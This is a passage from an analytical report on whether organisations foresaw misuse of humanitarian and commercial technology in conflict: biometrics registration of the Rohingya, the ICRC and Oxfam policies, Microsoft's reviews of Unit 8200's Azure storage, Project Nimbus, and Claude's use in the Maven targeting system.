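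The four offices whose recommendations nobody followed up are the clearest examples of ignored assessments. DOTS comes close, but there WFP left concerns and an audit unaddressed, and it is not publicly known whether WFP ever made an impact assessment of the platform. The remedy for ignored assessments is a person with a deadline and the power to stop the project. WFP's privacy office had no power over country offices and, in 2022, no way to see their assessments.

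The rate of completed assessments is a poor target on its own, as a hypothetical example shows. Four in nine WFP offices had completed an assessment. Suppose half of all assessments name the hostile user, and half of those lead to a change. Then only one office in nine is protected. If headquarters made every office do an assessment and changed nothing else, the share would rise to one in four, and probably less, because offices that do assessments under orders are likely to do them worse.

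### What an audit can show

Audits are most reliable at identifying missing assessments. If an office has no assessment to show auditors, there is little to dispute, and the office has no reason to pretend otherwise. Auditors are also good at tracing where a recommendation was dropped, because they can compare the assessment with the risk register and the contract.

The audits are much weaker evidence of whether an assessment was good. The 2023 auditors measured partners against international standards for managing information security and privacy, which are suited to checking whether a charity has a retention policy or encrypts its files. A charity could meet all of these standards and still collect every family's religion in a country where people are killed for theirs. The auditors also drew their sample from partnerships with charities, while the partner in the Rohingya case was a government.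 They did list the lack of standard agreements with government partners as one cause of the gaps. Another WFP audit, of the digital services the agency supplies to governments, found that WFP did not know the total value of those projects.

An audit also cannot show what difference an assessment makes, so nobody knows whether an assessment would have prevented any harm in the five offices without one, or whether the four offices that had one were safer. To find out, WFP would have to compare later incidents across many offices, but the partners in the sample were not even reporting stolen laptops.

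The 2023 report came out 17 months after the period it covered, when Sudan was already at war. WFP's published audits also show the status of agreed actions only on the day of issue, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the assessment tools due in March 2024 were ever delivered. When managers leave an action undone for too long, the auditors can send them a memorandum about the remaining risk and then close the action in the internal audit database. The auditors tell senior management and the board about these closures, but a count of closed actions would still include them.

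## Warnings made in advance and decisions not to collect data

Auditors can find a missing assessment only after an agency has collected the data. Some people saw the danger sooner and wrote it down or acted on it, so their foresight can be checked against what happened.

### A warning about the Rohingya register

Zara Rahman is a researcher who had reported in 2015 on Bangladesh's plan to demand biometric data from everyone with a SIM card. In 2017 she wrote about the risks of UNHCR collecting biometrics from the Rohingya. By Rahman's own account four years later, she made three predictions:

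1. Somebody could use the data to drive refugees back against their will.
2. Refugees might believe that they had to give their data to get aid.
3. Once UNHCR had collected or shared the data, it would be virtually impossible to get rid of.

Rahman read the 2021 Human Rights Watch findings as showing that these worst cases had come true. The three predictions are specific enough to check, though people looking back tend to remember predictions that held up.

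The warning about forced return had only partly come true. Rahman points out that Bangladesh used names from the database when it tried to begin returns in 2019, but Human Rights Watch found that Bangladesh had not forced anyone back.

Her second prediction has the best support, since nearly all the refugees interviewed thought they were registering for the card that gave them food and health care. This should not have surprised UNHCR, which had told staff in its own repatriation handbook never to link registration directly with signing up for return, because refugees might think they had to sign up to get help. UNHCR replied that this rule did not cover checks on who was eligible to return. It had expected refugees to understand the same distinction between an eligibility check and signing up to return.

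The third prediction was almost certain to come true once any copy of the data left UNHCR's control. Rahman wrote that Myanmar's army now held the biometric data of 830,000 people. Human Rights Watch's examples are photographs and images of thumbprints, not iris scans, so Myanmar may hold less than she feared. But it holds enough to identify people, and nobody can make it delete the files.

Refugees made much the same predictions. Global Voices reported that many feared their Smart Card data would end up in the system for Myanmar's National Verification Card, which marked Rohingya as foreigners and was called the "genocide card" by some. In early 2018 a Myanmar minister visited the camps and said those cards would help verify people who returned. One man told Human Rights Watch that refugees had at first refused to register, and that UNHCR staff had promised not to share anything with Myanmar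 without permission but nobody came back to ask for it. In March 2018, three months before the joint registration began, Biometric Update's *Oxfam weighs use of biometrics for humanitarian aid in new report* reported a warning that the data could hurt the refugees if their persecutors obtained it.

UNHCR and Bangladesh went ahead with the registration despite early warnings from several sources. People who thought the risk too high could protest or write articles, but they had no say in the decision.

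### Oxfam's moratorium

Oxfam, an international aid charity, did have a say over its own programmes, and in 2015 it imposed a two-year moratorium on introducing biometrics into them. It recorded its reasons in an internal paper, so the earliest public account of them is a study it commissioned near the end of the moratorium, The Engine Room and Oxfam's *Biometrics in the Humanitarian Sector* (2018). The Engine Room is a non-profit that advises on technology and data. Rahman was its lead researcher on the study, so the Rohingya warning and the Oxfam study are not independent examples of foresight.

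The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed people in the sector between December 2017 and March 2018. They warned that the government of a host country, or of the country refugees had fled, could request or demand an agency's database and use it for policing or security screening. Lebanon had already claimed a right to UNHCR's biometric data. Thieves or spies could also take the data, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that American and British intelligence had targeted UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and Médecins Sans Frontières. An agency can correct most mistakes with data, but not the exposure of fingerprints, because they cannot be replaced.

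The study acknowledges that the evidence is weak on both sides. Some interviewees described refusals, reporting that more than 70% of veiled Muslim women in Bangladesh would not have their irises scanned or photographs taken. UNHCR staff in Jordan had seen hardly any refusals. Interviews also suggested that UNHCR treated refusing biometrics as refusing registration, in which case a low number of refusals is weak evidence of what people wanted.

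The researchers concluded that the risks "far outweigh the potential benefits in almost all cases". They left their specific recommendations to Oxfam out of the published version.

In 2021 Oxfam replaced its ban with a policy that allows biometrics under certain conditions, according to Biometric Update's *Oxfam approves policy to use biometrics in humanitarian programs*. Staff must start with a defined use and a storage plan, offer people a real choice, and explain their judgement where consent is impossible. Where it can, Oxfam will leave people in control of their own data. It will not store biometrics at field level, which helps where fighters may capture an office, but data stored elsewhere must still be protected from hackers and court orders. The policy appears to remain in force, since the data protection policy that Oxfam GB (2025), the British affiliate, approved in July 2025 lists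 it among related documents.

Oxfam meets the first and third conditions for a catch, because it held back before collecting anything. Whether it meets the second depends on what the 2015 paper said, because the public reasoning, which cited a hostile government and a demand for the database, came three years after the decision.

### The ICRC's card

The ICRC's reasoning is easier to follow because it published both the rules and an explanation. In *Reflecting on the International Committee of the Red Cross's Biometric Policy*, Hayes and Marelli (2023) describe the process they took part in, one as an outside legal adviser and the other as head of the data protection office. In early 2018, when many staff wanted to use more biometrics, the ICRC's directorate asked for an assessment of the operational, ethical and reputational risks. The work took 18 months and covered every use of biometrics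 the ICRC was making or considering.

For each use, the reviewers asked whether the ICRC could do the job some other way. The ICRC may need DNA or a match between two photographs to identify human remains or trace a missing child, and it approved those uses. But agencies have always handed out food without fingerprints. The ICRC wanted them there for efficiency, and the reviewers decided that this did not outweigh the danger of a permanent record that could reach the government or armed group a person had fled.

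The ICRC then looked for a design that would keep some of the benefit of biometrics. A biometric system can check that a person collecting food is the person on the ration card, which takes a single comparison, or search everyone's records to see whether a new arrival has registered before, which requires a database. The ICRC allowed the first use and ruled out the second. It may put a person's fingerprint on a card that the person keeps, but it stores no copy. People who change their minds can return or destroy the card.

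In *Facilitating innovation, ensuring protection*, published in October 2019, the ICRC wrote that if authorities tried to compel agencies in a country to hand over biometrics, it would have none to give. This protects people if the ICRC is ordered to hand over fingerprints, but not if it is ordered to start collecting them. A soldier at a checkpoint can also demand a person's card, or find it in a search, and learn that its owner receives aid.

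The ICRC's assembly adopted rules on biometrics on 28 August 2019 (ICRC, 2019). Before any new biometric project, staff must assess the risk that the ICRC or its partners "may not be in a position to resist" official requests for the data, which means considering who might ask for it. People who refuse to give biometrics must still get the service, unless the service cannot work without biometrics.

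The ICRC may pass biometrics to a government only if five conditions hold:

- The transfer is in someone's vital interest.
- The authority needs the data for a humanitarian duty.
- The person knows about it and does not object, unless that person is missing.
- An impact assessment finds no overriding risk.
- The authority promises in writing to use the data for nothing else.

The last is the weakest, as UNHCR's experience with a signed memorandum in Bangladesh shows.

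The ICRC's policy is the clearest example among the aid agencies' policies of catching a potential misuse in advance. The ICRC did its review before building any biometric database, foresaw that the authorities would demand the data, and chose a different design. It identified a type of hostile user rather than a particular security service, which is as specific as a rule for more than 90 countries can be. Nobody has shown that the policy prevented harm, and the ICRC says most government requests for aid agencies' biometric data never become public.

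The policy covers biometrics but not names, so it did not protect the people whose details hackers reached in the ICRC's missing-persons files. The card also cannot stop someone from registering twice to get a second ration, because they can leave the first card at home.

EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) worked on that problem in *Janus* with members of the ICRC's data protection office. In their design, staff at the registration desk scan a new arrival, and the system returns only a yes or no on whether that person has already registered. One version splits each stored scan into two shares, one held at the desk and the other on the aid organisation's server, so that stealing one share reveals nothing. If fighters seize the desk, the organisation can cut it off remotely. The designers say they included this feature because the Taliban captured scanners in Afghanistan. They sized the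 system for around 10,000 people, which covers most ICRC programmes, and tested it without collecting anyone's biometrics.

The ICRC promised to review its 2019 biometrics policy at least every three years, so reviews were due in 2022 and 2025. The ICRC says it revised its general data rules in 2025, but its biometrics page still has the 2019 text. Either the reviews found nothing to change or their results are not public.

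### The case for collecting the data

An agency that collects no biometrics may still do harm, because aid money is limited. Rausch, Chatel and Lueks (2026), in *xDup*, cite estimates that as many as 15% of registrations are duplicates. In a programme with 100,000 registrations, 15,000 rations could go to people who already have one, while others get nothing.

Robert Kirkpatrick, who led UN Global Pulse, used the term "missed use" for the harm caused by not using data. In *For humanitarian orgs, a fine line between data misuse and missed use* (Cheney, 2019), he argued that rules on data weigh the risk to privacy but give too little weight to the harms that using the data could prevent. An assessor who scores only the dangers of a project will always find that doing nothing is safest, because the score leaves out the people who go hungry as a result.

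The argument is sound, and the handbook's question about who bears a risk also applies to a decision not to collect data. But the argument doesn't settle how much data an agency needs. One of Cheney's examples is a measles campaign in Ethiopia, where the health ministry and the software company Zenysis combined data to decide in which districts to vaccinate older children as well as the under-fives. The company's founder put the saving at $30 million, which is a vendor's estimate. Choosing between districts does not require a file on each child.

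Cheney also recalls the fake vaccination campaign that the United States used to look for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. Public health officials say the resulting loss of trust could set vaccination back by decades. Misuse can therefore cause missed use, on a scale that no privacy assessment of the original operation would have identified.

The best figures on fraud come from Kenya. From October 2013, refugees collecting food in the Dadaab and Kakuma camps had their ration cards and fingerprints checked against UNHCR's records. According to WFP, staff could use a photograph or a short interview if the prints did not match. A joint inspection report published by WFP (2015) estimated savings of $1.4 million a month and a return of about 1,300% over five years. It also found that the project had contributed to a 21% fall in the number of people receiving food between September 2013 and May 2014.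 The Pulitzer Center gives the cost of developing and introducing the system as $5.143 million, which the estimated savings would cover in less than four months.

According to the study for Oxfam, there was no known public attempt to compare the cost of biometrics with the cost of fraud, but the Kenya inspection had come close to one three years earlier. However, the 21% fall in recipients measures fraud only if everyone who dropped out was ineligible. Some had probably left the camps or were collecting on somebody else's card. Others may have been entitled to food but unable to get it because they were ill or frightened, or because their fingerprints had been badly recorded. The inspectors noted that nobody had evaluated the effect on refugees' protection during the change. Donors had been "signalling fatigue", as the agencies put it, and the savings helped to restore their confidence. That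 benefits refugees if it keeps food coming, but it also gave the agencies a reason to favour the 21% figure.

Much of the saving in Kenya might have been possible under the ICRC's policy, without a central database. The check compared the person at the counter with the record belonging to that person's card, and a fingerprint stored on the card would allow the same comparison.

Aid agencies in Ukraine also reduced duplicate payments without relying on fingerprints. By the end of 2024, they had saved an estimated $207 million in duplicate cash payments by comparing their payment lists, according to ReliefWeb. The main platform for this was WFP's Building Blocks, which stores anonymous identifiers and no names, birth dates or biometrics, according to Center for Digital Future's *Building Blocks*. The saving is the sector's own estimate, but it is the largest of these figures.

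Comparing lists that way requires an identifier that every agency records identically, and people who fled without papers often lack one. Rausch and colleagues designed a system that matches names and birth dates even when a clerk has misspelt one. Each agency converts its records into codes, and the two agencies' computers find the near-matches without either agency seeing the other's list. On invented data, the system missed 0.6% of duplicates and took about three hours at the scale of a real programme. Rausch and colleagues say every such system has the same weakness. An armed group that captured one agency's office could keep entering names to learn who had registered with another agency. Limits on the number of queries would slow this down but not prevent it.

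Speed is the other claimed benefit. *UNHCR WFP joint update on use of biometrics* (2020) reports that an iris check at food distribution in Kenya's camps takes a few seconds per household. It is less clear whether biometrics make registration itself faster, and the people The Engine Room and Oxfam interviewed disagreed. The strongest example in their study comes from Jordan, where UNHCR could send refugees' iris data straight to a bank, so they could open accounts without waiting months for a government identity card. A family without cash can come to serious harm in that time.

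This makes a good case for checking cards and comparing lists. The case for a central store of biometrics is narrower and applies where people have no papers, double registration is common, and names are too unreliable to match.

### What the successful cases had in common

Four decisions so far look like successful foresight: the two policies, the decision by Syrian hospital staff to keep their hospitals' coordinates off the UN's list, and the decision by some Afghans to hide their profession when they registered for identity cards. Rahman's warning is a useful comparison because it was accurate but failed.

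| Who | Local knowledge | Adversary in mind | Authority to refuse | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian hospital staff | Yes | Air forces on the UN's mailing list | Yes | Stay off the list |
| Afghan judges | Yes | The Taliban | Only where clerks took their word | Name another job |
| Oxfam | General | Governments, by 2018 | Yes | Carry on as before |
| ICRC | General | Authorities demanding data | Yes | A card and no database |
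| Rahman | Yes | Whoever might force refugees back | No | A separate exercise for return, which others later proposed |

The test counts a warning as a catch only if something changed, so the successes almost automatically involve people with the authority to refuse. That makes them weak evidence that authority was the decisive difference. The table is more informative about the alternatives, which were easy to accept in every success. Neither charity had to dismantle an existing system, and the judges and hospital staff gave up almost nothing. None of these cases shows what an organisation does when it foresees a danger but would have to give up a lot to avoid it.

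The ICRC was also in an unusually good position to refuse. Its typical programme serves between 1,000 and 10,000 people, its immunities protect it from court orders, and identifying people is seldom its job. UNHCR has a mandate to identify refugees and give them documents, as Hayes and Marelli acknowledge, and it was working with a government that wanted the data. A UNHCR official could have applied the same reasoning as the ICRC and still favoured registration.

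These four cases are a very small sample, and not a random one. They are public because an organisation was proud of a policy or because a researcher happened to interview someone who had been careful. There may be many people who knew the place, could say what the danger was and had the power to refuse, but went ahead anyway, and nobody would have had a reason to write about them.

An AI company that sells to armies can refuse from the start by declining a contract. Local knowledge is harder for it to get, and refusing may be costly because it usually has no other customer to replace a large one. It could still adopt the ICRC's standing question and ask before each sale whether it could resist if the authorities wanted something more.

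## What company reviews found about commercial technology used by armed forces

Companies have had their own standard since 2011 for asking in advance how customers might use what they sell. But Microsoft did not open a formal inquiry into what an Israeli intelligence unit was storing on its servers until August 2025, about three years after the unit reportedly began keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there.

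### Due diligence in peace and in war

Human rights due diligence is a company's process for finding and addressing harm to people that is linked to its products and customers. It comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 and which Microsoft and many other companies say they follow. An aid agency's impact assessment usually covers one system, while due diligence covers everything a company sells, including what customers do with it, for as long as the company sells it.

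The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* describes the UN's advice to technology companies. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop, while one whose product is only linked to the harm through a customer should try to influence the customer. But a company can also count as contributing when somebody else uses its product to do the harm, so a cloud provider cannot assume that it only has to try to influence its customer.

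The Guiding Principles don't lay down a separate procedure for war. They ask for more care where the risk is higher, and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020) explains when a company should "heighten" its due diligence. The signs fall into four groups:

- armed conflict or other instability, such as an abrupt change of regime
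- weak state structures, such as courts that are not independent or security forces outside civilian control
- a record of serious violations of human rights or the laws of war
- warning signals, such as emergency laws or a state mobilising against a particular group

In *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for Tech Companies*, BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, defines heightened due diligence as ordinary due diligence plus "conflict sensitivity". This means a company has to consider how its product could affect the conflict itself as well as the people in it. For example, a service that translates intercepted messages for an army may lead to a wrongful arrest and may also help that army hold a town.

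The Guiding Principles are voluntary, but the Working Group points out that the laws of war bind any company, manager or employee whose activities are closely linked to an armed conflict. Logistical support can create such a link, even if the company did not mean to help either side.

When Microsoft's chief executive met the head of the Israeli unit in late 2021, Israel had occupied the West Bank for 54 years and had fought a war in Gaza that May. A company applying the Working Group's list of warning signs would easily have found a reason to look more closely. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) makes the same argument. However, the list identifies countries rather than customers, so the same signs apply to a bakery in Tel Aviv and a military unit that taps phones.

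### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's first review followed press reports and protests by its own staff. On 15 May 2025 the company announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and that an outside firm had gathered more facts (Microsoft, 2025). It said it had found "no evidence" that anyone had used its Azure cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It also said that militaries typically use their own software, or software from defence suppliers, for surveillance.

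That finding stood for 12 weeks, until the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation on 6 August. It was based on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and a cache of leaked Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200 had been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store everyone's. The unit's stated goal was "a million calls an hour".

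Engineers from Microsoft and the Israeli military's Unit 8200 built a separate, customised area within Azure and were in daily contact. Some of the Microsoft engineers had served in the unit. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, though it is unclear how much belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the unit's recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank.

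Microsoft replied that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity. The army's spokesperson first said that the military's dealings with companies were legally supervised, then denied in a second statement that Microsoft had ever worked with the military on storing or processing data.

Microsoft's second review contradicted that denial. On 15 August the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants. On 25 September its president told staff that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore shut off certain subscriptions held by a unit in the ministry.

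The second review found in six weeks what the first had missed, possibly because the first relied on asking people. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, concludes in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that staff in Israel who understood the military purpose had told headquarters the least. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* (May 2026) that the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary was leaving after an internal investigation and that Microsoft France would manage the office. Microsoft has not publicly linked the departure to the review.

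Some staff may not have been free to talk. An Israeli employee with a security clearance could break the law by telling headquarters in the United States what a secret project was for. Any company reviewing a foreign military customer faces this problem, because the employees who know most may have the strongest legal reason to keep quiet.

The unit lost a supplier in the shutdown but probably kept its recordings. Sources told the Guardian that the unit appeared to have moved them out of the Netherlands soon after the August article, and that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

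Microsoft's review does not count as a catch because it came years after the unit got access. With journalists' help, the reviewers identified a user and a route, and the company changed what it sold. But as far as outsiders can tell, nobody asked the question at the start. The leaked summaries of the 2021 meeting, where the unit discussed moving up to 70% of its data to Azure, do not mention Palestinians. In 2023, Microsoft staff wrote that the partnership could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

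In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, considering each request individually and refusing some. If it refused any because of how the military might use the help, it caught a possible misuse in advance, but it has not said what it refused or why. It still seems odd that a few weeks of emergency requests got closer scrutiny than an ordinary commercial contract that ran for years.

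### What a provider can see

In June 2026 Microsoft closed the matter with a five-page report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company, Covington and the consultants worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. They did not look at what the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not open their files for this kind of inquiry.

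Microsoft's promise not to read customers' content protects hospitals and aid agencies that use Azure. They need to know that Microsoft's staff cannot read their records whenever a newspaper makes an allegation. But the promise also means that Microsoft has never confirmed that Unit 8200's files were phone calls, let alone that anyone used them to pick targets. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026) reported that Unit 8200 had violated the terms of service. Microsoft was more careful, saying that it found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the terms.

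How much a provider can see depends mostly on where the customer does the work.

| Where the work runs | What the provider can see |
|---|---|
| The customer's own servers | Nothing after the sale, in Microsoft's account of its own software |
| Another company's cloud | Nothing |
| The provider's cloud | Bills, storage volumes, the services in use, emails with the customer; not the content, unless the provider breaks its own rule |
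| Another company's product with the provider's model inside | Whatever that company and the customer choose to pass on |

Storage bills are weaker evidence than they look, because the amount of data stored indicates little about what the files contain. The reporters equated the 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours of audio, which implies a rate of 128 kilobits a second, a common setting for music files. At the 64 kilobits a second of a traditional phone line, the same space would hold about 400 million hours. It could also hold drone video or years of office backups.

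But Microsoft also knew who the customer was. A unit that intercepts communications wanted a separate area, said it had run out of space, and was storing audio. A ministry account was also buying machine translation. Each fact is harmless alone, but together they describe fairly completely what the unit was doing, so the mosaic effect applies to a supplier's own records too. One intelligence source said of Microsoft's local executives that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

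This weakens the argument that customer privacy kept Microsoft from knowing. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that the company "could not access". Microsoft could not access the recordings, but it could have asked the ministry in 2021 to explain their purpose, as it did in 2025. The ministry might have lied or declined to answer, though Microsoft would have learned something from a refusal.

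Other companies are still working out how to do this. In 2026, the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and rights groups, held a call on how to understand the effects of tech infrastructure services when the customer is a government. The initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) reports on the call.

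### Five promises and the objections to them

Microsoft's summary lists five changes:

1. A stronger review before it signs contracts related to national security.
2. A review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some markets outside the United States.
3. Periodic reviews of its acceptable use and national security policies when circumstances change, with more due diligence in conflict areas.
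4. Clearer guidance for employees on what customers may do with its products, and on when to escalate a concern.
5. More ways to report concerns, including an anonymous channel called Trusted Technology Review.

Only the first measure would work before a customer gets access, so only it could catch misuse in advance. The second addresses the most likely reason the first review failed. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that this measure concerns staff whose clearances come from foreign governments. The third would have mattered in October 2023, when a contract signed under different circumstances continued into a much larger war. None of the five measures lets Microsoft see more of what customers do on their own servers.

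The Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft's Summary-of-Findings Report* calls the summary "wholly inadequate". The shareholders who had been pressing Microsoft object that it covers only one contract, sets out vague steps that Microsoft had mostly announced already, and does not discuss remedy for the people harmed. Their strongest point is that the misuse came to light through journalism rather than Microsoft's due diligence.

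The investors have less support for their claim that the summary confirms the ministry stored recordings from mass surveillance. The passage they quote is Microsoft's description of what the Guardian alleged. The investors should keep the difference between allegation and confirmation clear, because it is the strongest reason to ask for more information.

The same investors argue in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that employees had raised these risks since 2024, and that Microsoft fired four workers who took part in protests in 2025. They call the firings apparent retaliation, which may deter others from reporting, even through an anonymous channel.

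Other critics wanted Microsoft to examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and explain how it would compensate Palestinians. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admonished for role in facilitating Gaza genocide* reports that six civil society groups made these demands in a letter, which called the risk "foreseeable and preventable" given the unit's history. One of the signatories was the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF's *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026) contrasts Microsoft favorably with competitors that had done nothing, but notes that the company had not said exactly which services it suspended.

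The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025) quotes Microsoft's board as describing its due diligence as a "longstanding robust" programme in line with UN and other international standards. At the annual meeting in December 2025, just over 26% of votes backed a proposal for a report on how well that programme works. JLens, a Jewish investor group that opposed the proposal, called it politically motivated and aimed at Israel. The version of the proposal due for a vote on 8 December 2026 also cites Microsoft's dealings with a Chinese surveillance company, a planned data centre in Saudi Arabia and the US immigration service, which answers part of that complaint.

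### Warnings before Project Nimbus

Microsoft's defence is that its headquarters did not know, which Google would find harder to argue about Project Nimbus. Under that contract, worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government, including the defence ministry, since 2021. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Google's lawyers and policy staff, and outside consultants, had warned before the signing that Israel could use the services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank.

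In May 2025 The Intercept described an internal Google report from the same period, in which staff expected the company to have very little view of what Israel did with the services and little power to restrict it. According to the report, BSR, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended keeping machine-learning and AI tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers.

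Google signed the Nimbus contract, and there is no public sign that it adopted BSR's restriction. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that a Google employee had pressed colleagues after the October 2023 attack to give Israel's defence ministry more access to AI tools, warning that the ministry would otherwise turn to Amazon. Google has responded to reports about Nimbus by saying that Israeli ministries use its ordinary commercial cloud under its ordinary terms, and that the work is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence.

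That reply concerns what the contract is for. Google's staff had worried about what the customer might do regardless of the contract's purpose, and they expected to see very little of this, so Google's assurance is weakest on the point they raised. EFF also wrote to both companies to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises. EFF says that neither gave a substantive answer and that Amazon did not acknowledge the letter.

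Israel, as the customer, had also assessed its risks. In 2022 its justice ministry warned in an internal opinion that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Google and Amazon reportedly agreed to what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls a "winking mechanism", a way to tell Israel when they had given Israeli data to foreign courts or investigators. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus terms also stop the two companies from cutting off government users, even if those users break the companies' rules. Both companies have denied evading legal obligations.

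The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. Microsoft had no Nimbus contract and kept the data in Europe, so it retained the power to stop service, which its competitors seem to have signed away. However, it had done less than Google to foresee that it might need that power.

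Nimbus meets the first two conditions for a catch. Google's advisers considered the danger before the signing, and they could name the Israeli military and describe how it might use the tools. Nothing public suggests that their advice changed the design, the customer or the decision. The evidence comes from leaks, so Google may have made smaller changes that never became public, but its main recorded response to the warning was to go ahead with the contract.

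BSR also did an assessment for Facebook in Myanmar, which the company commissioned in 2018, the year after the army drove out the Rohingya. Military officers and others had used the platform to spread hatred against the Rohingya, and local activists had been warning the company for years. BSR concluded that Facebook had not done enough to keep people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. The assessment led Facebook to change how it moderated content and could help before the next election, but it came too late to prevent the harm to the people already in the camps in Bangladesh.

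### The case for selling to armies

A company can sell technology to an army without failing at due diligence. Armies need translation and secure storage to defend people. When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine moved government data to foreign clouds so that it would not lose the only copy if Russia captured a building. Microsoft says that much of its work for Israel protects the country's networks from attack, and most critics have not asked it to stop this protection.

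Even the project that Microsoft cut off had a serious argument behind it. Sariel wrote about a wave of stabbings and car attacks in 2015, many by teenagers whom the security services had never heard of. Sariel thought some of the attackers had not known the day before that they would do it. Storing only suspects' calls cannot help stop someone who is not a suspect. Several intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the larger archive had saved Israeli lives, and one officer said it was reassuring that the system would pick up a caller who spoke of wanting to become a martyr.

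Nobody outside the army can check how many attacks the archive prevented. The same investigation quoted another officer, who had served in the West Bank, saying that when soldiers need to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Both accounts can be true, since an archive of everybody's calls will contain calls from the few people planning attacks and something compromising about almost anyone else. The security argument therefore supports searching the archive for threats better than it supports keeping it to use against whoever comes to the army's attention later. A supplier that cannot see the searches cannot tell which way the army is using the archive.

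Two further arguments apply to any military customer. The first is that refusing achieves little if a competitor will take the contract, as Google's employee warned and as Microsoft found when the unit planned to move to Amazon. This is a fair point about a single refusal, but it would be much weaker if the largest providers had the same rule, and switching still takes time and money. The second is that an elected government, answerable to courts and voters, should decide how its forces fight, rather than a software company. The American dispute over Claude was about that question.

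### Claude in the Maven targeting system

Maven Smart System is targeting software made by Palantir, which also supplies the World Food Programme. It scans satellite and drone feeds, flags possible targets and suggests weapons. Palantir built it for war, so an army that picks targets with it is using it as intended. Palantir integrated Claude, a large language model made by the AI company Anthropic, into Maven. Because Claude is a general-purpose model, its use there counts as conflict misuse even if it was lawful.

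In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract. According to IHRB, Claude was reportedly the most widely used advanced model on the military's classified networks. During renegotiations in February 2026, the Pentagon demanded wording that would allow "any lawful use". Anthropic read this as permission for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, and refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

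The Trump administration then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, which in effect barred the company from military contracts. No American company had received that label before. Anthropic sued, Microsoft filed a brief in its support, and a federal court issued a temporary restraining order.

The Pentagon's position has some merit, because Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and commanders have reason to worry about a tool whose maker can object in the middle of an operation. But the government could have bought another model. Labelling the company a security risk punished it for its terms, which makes it harder for future suppliers to set their own.

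The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, so that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

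Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. More than three months after the war began, Amodei said in The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played in that strike. This is plausible, because Claude reached the military through another company's product and on classified networks. But without knowing the model's role, he could not say whether Anthropic's safeguards had been relevant to the deaths of 120 children.

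Requiring a human decision can be a weak safeguard. The Decoder describes an Israeli system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. One intelligence source said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was male. The Israeli military disputes that account and says such systems only assist its analysts. Nobody has published comparable figures for Maven.

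Anthropic's position on the two uses it refused comes close to a catch. The Pentagon was asking for new wording, which suggests that the existing terms already excluded those uses. If so, Anthropic had named the customer and the uses before granting access, and its foresight shaped the contract. It then kept to those limits at considerable cost. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon was about to cross either one, so it is unclear whether the limits prevented anything.

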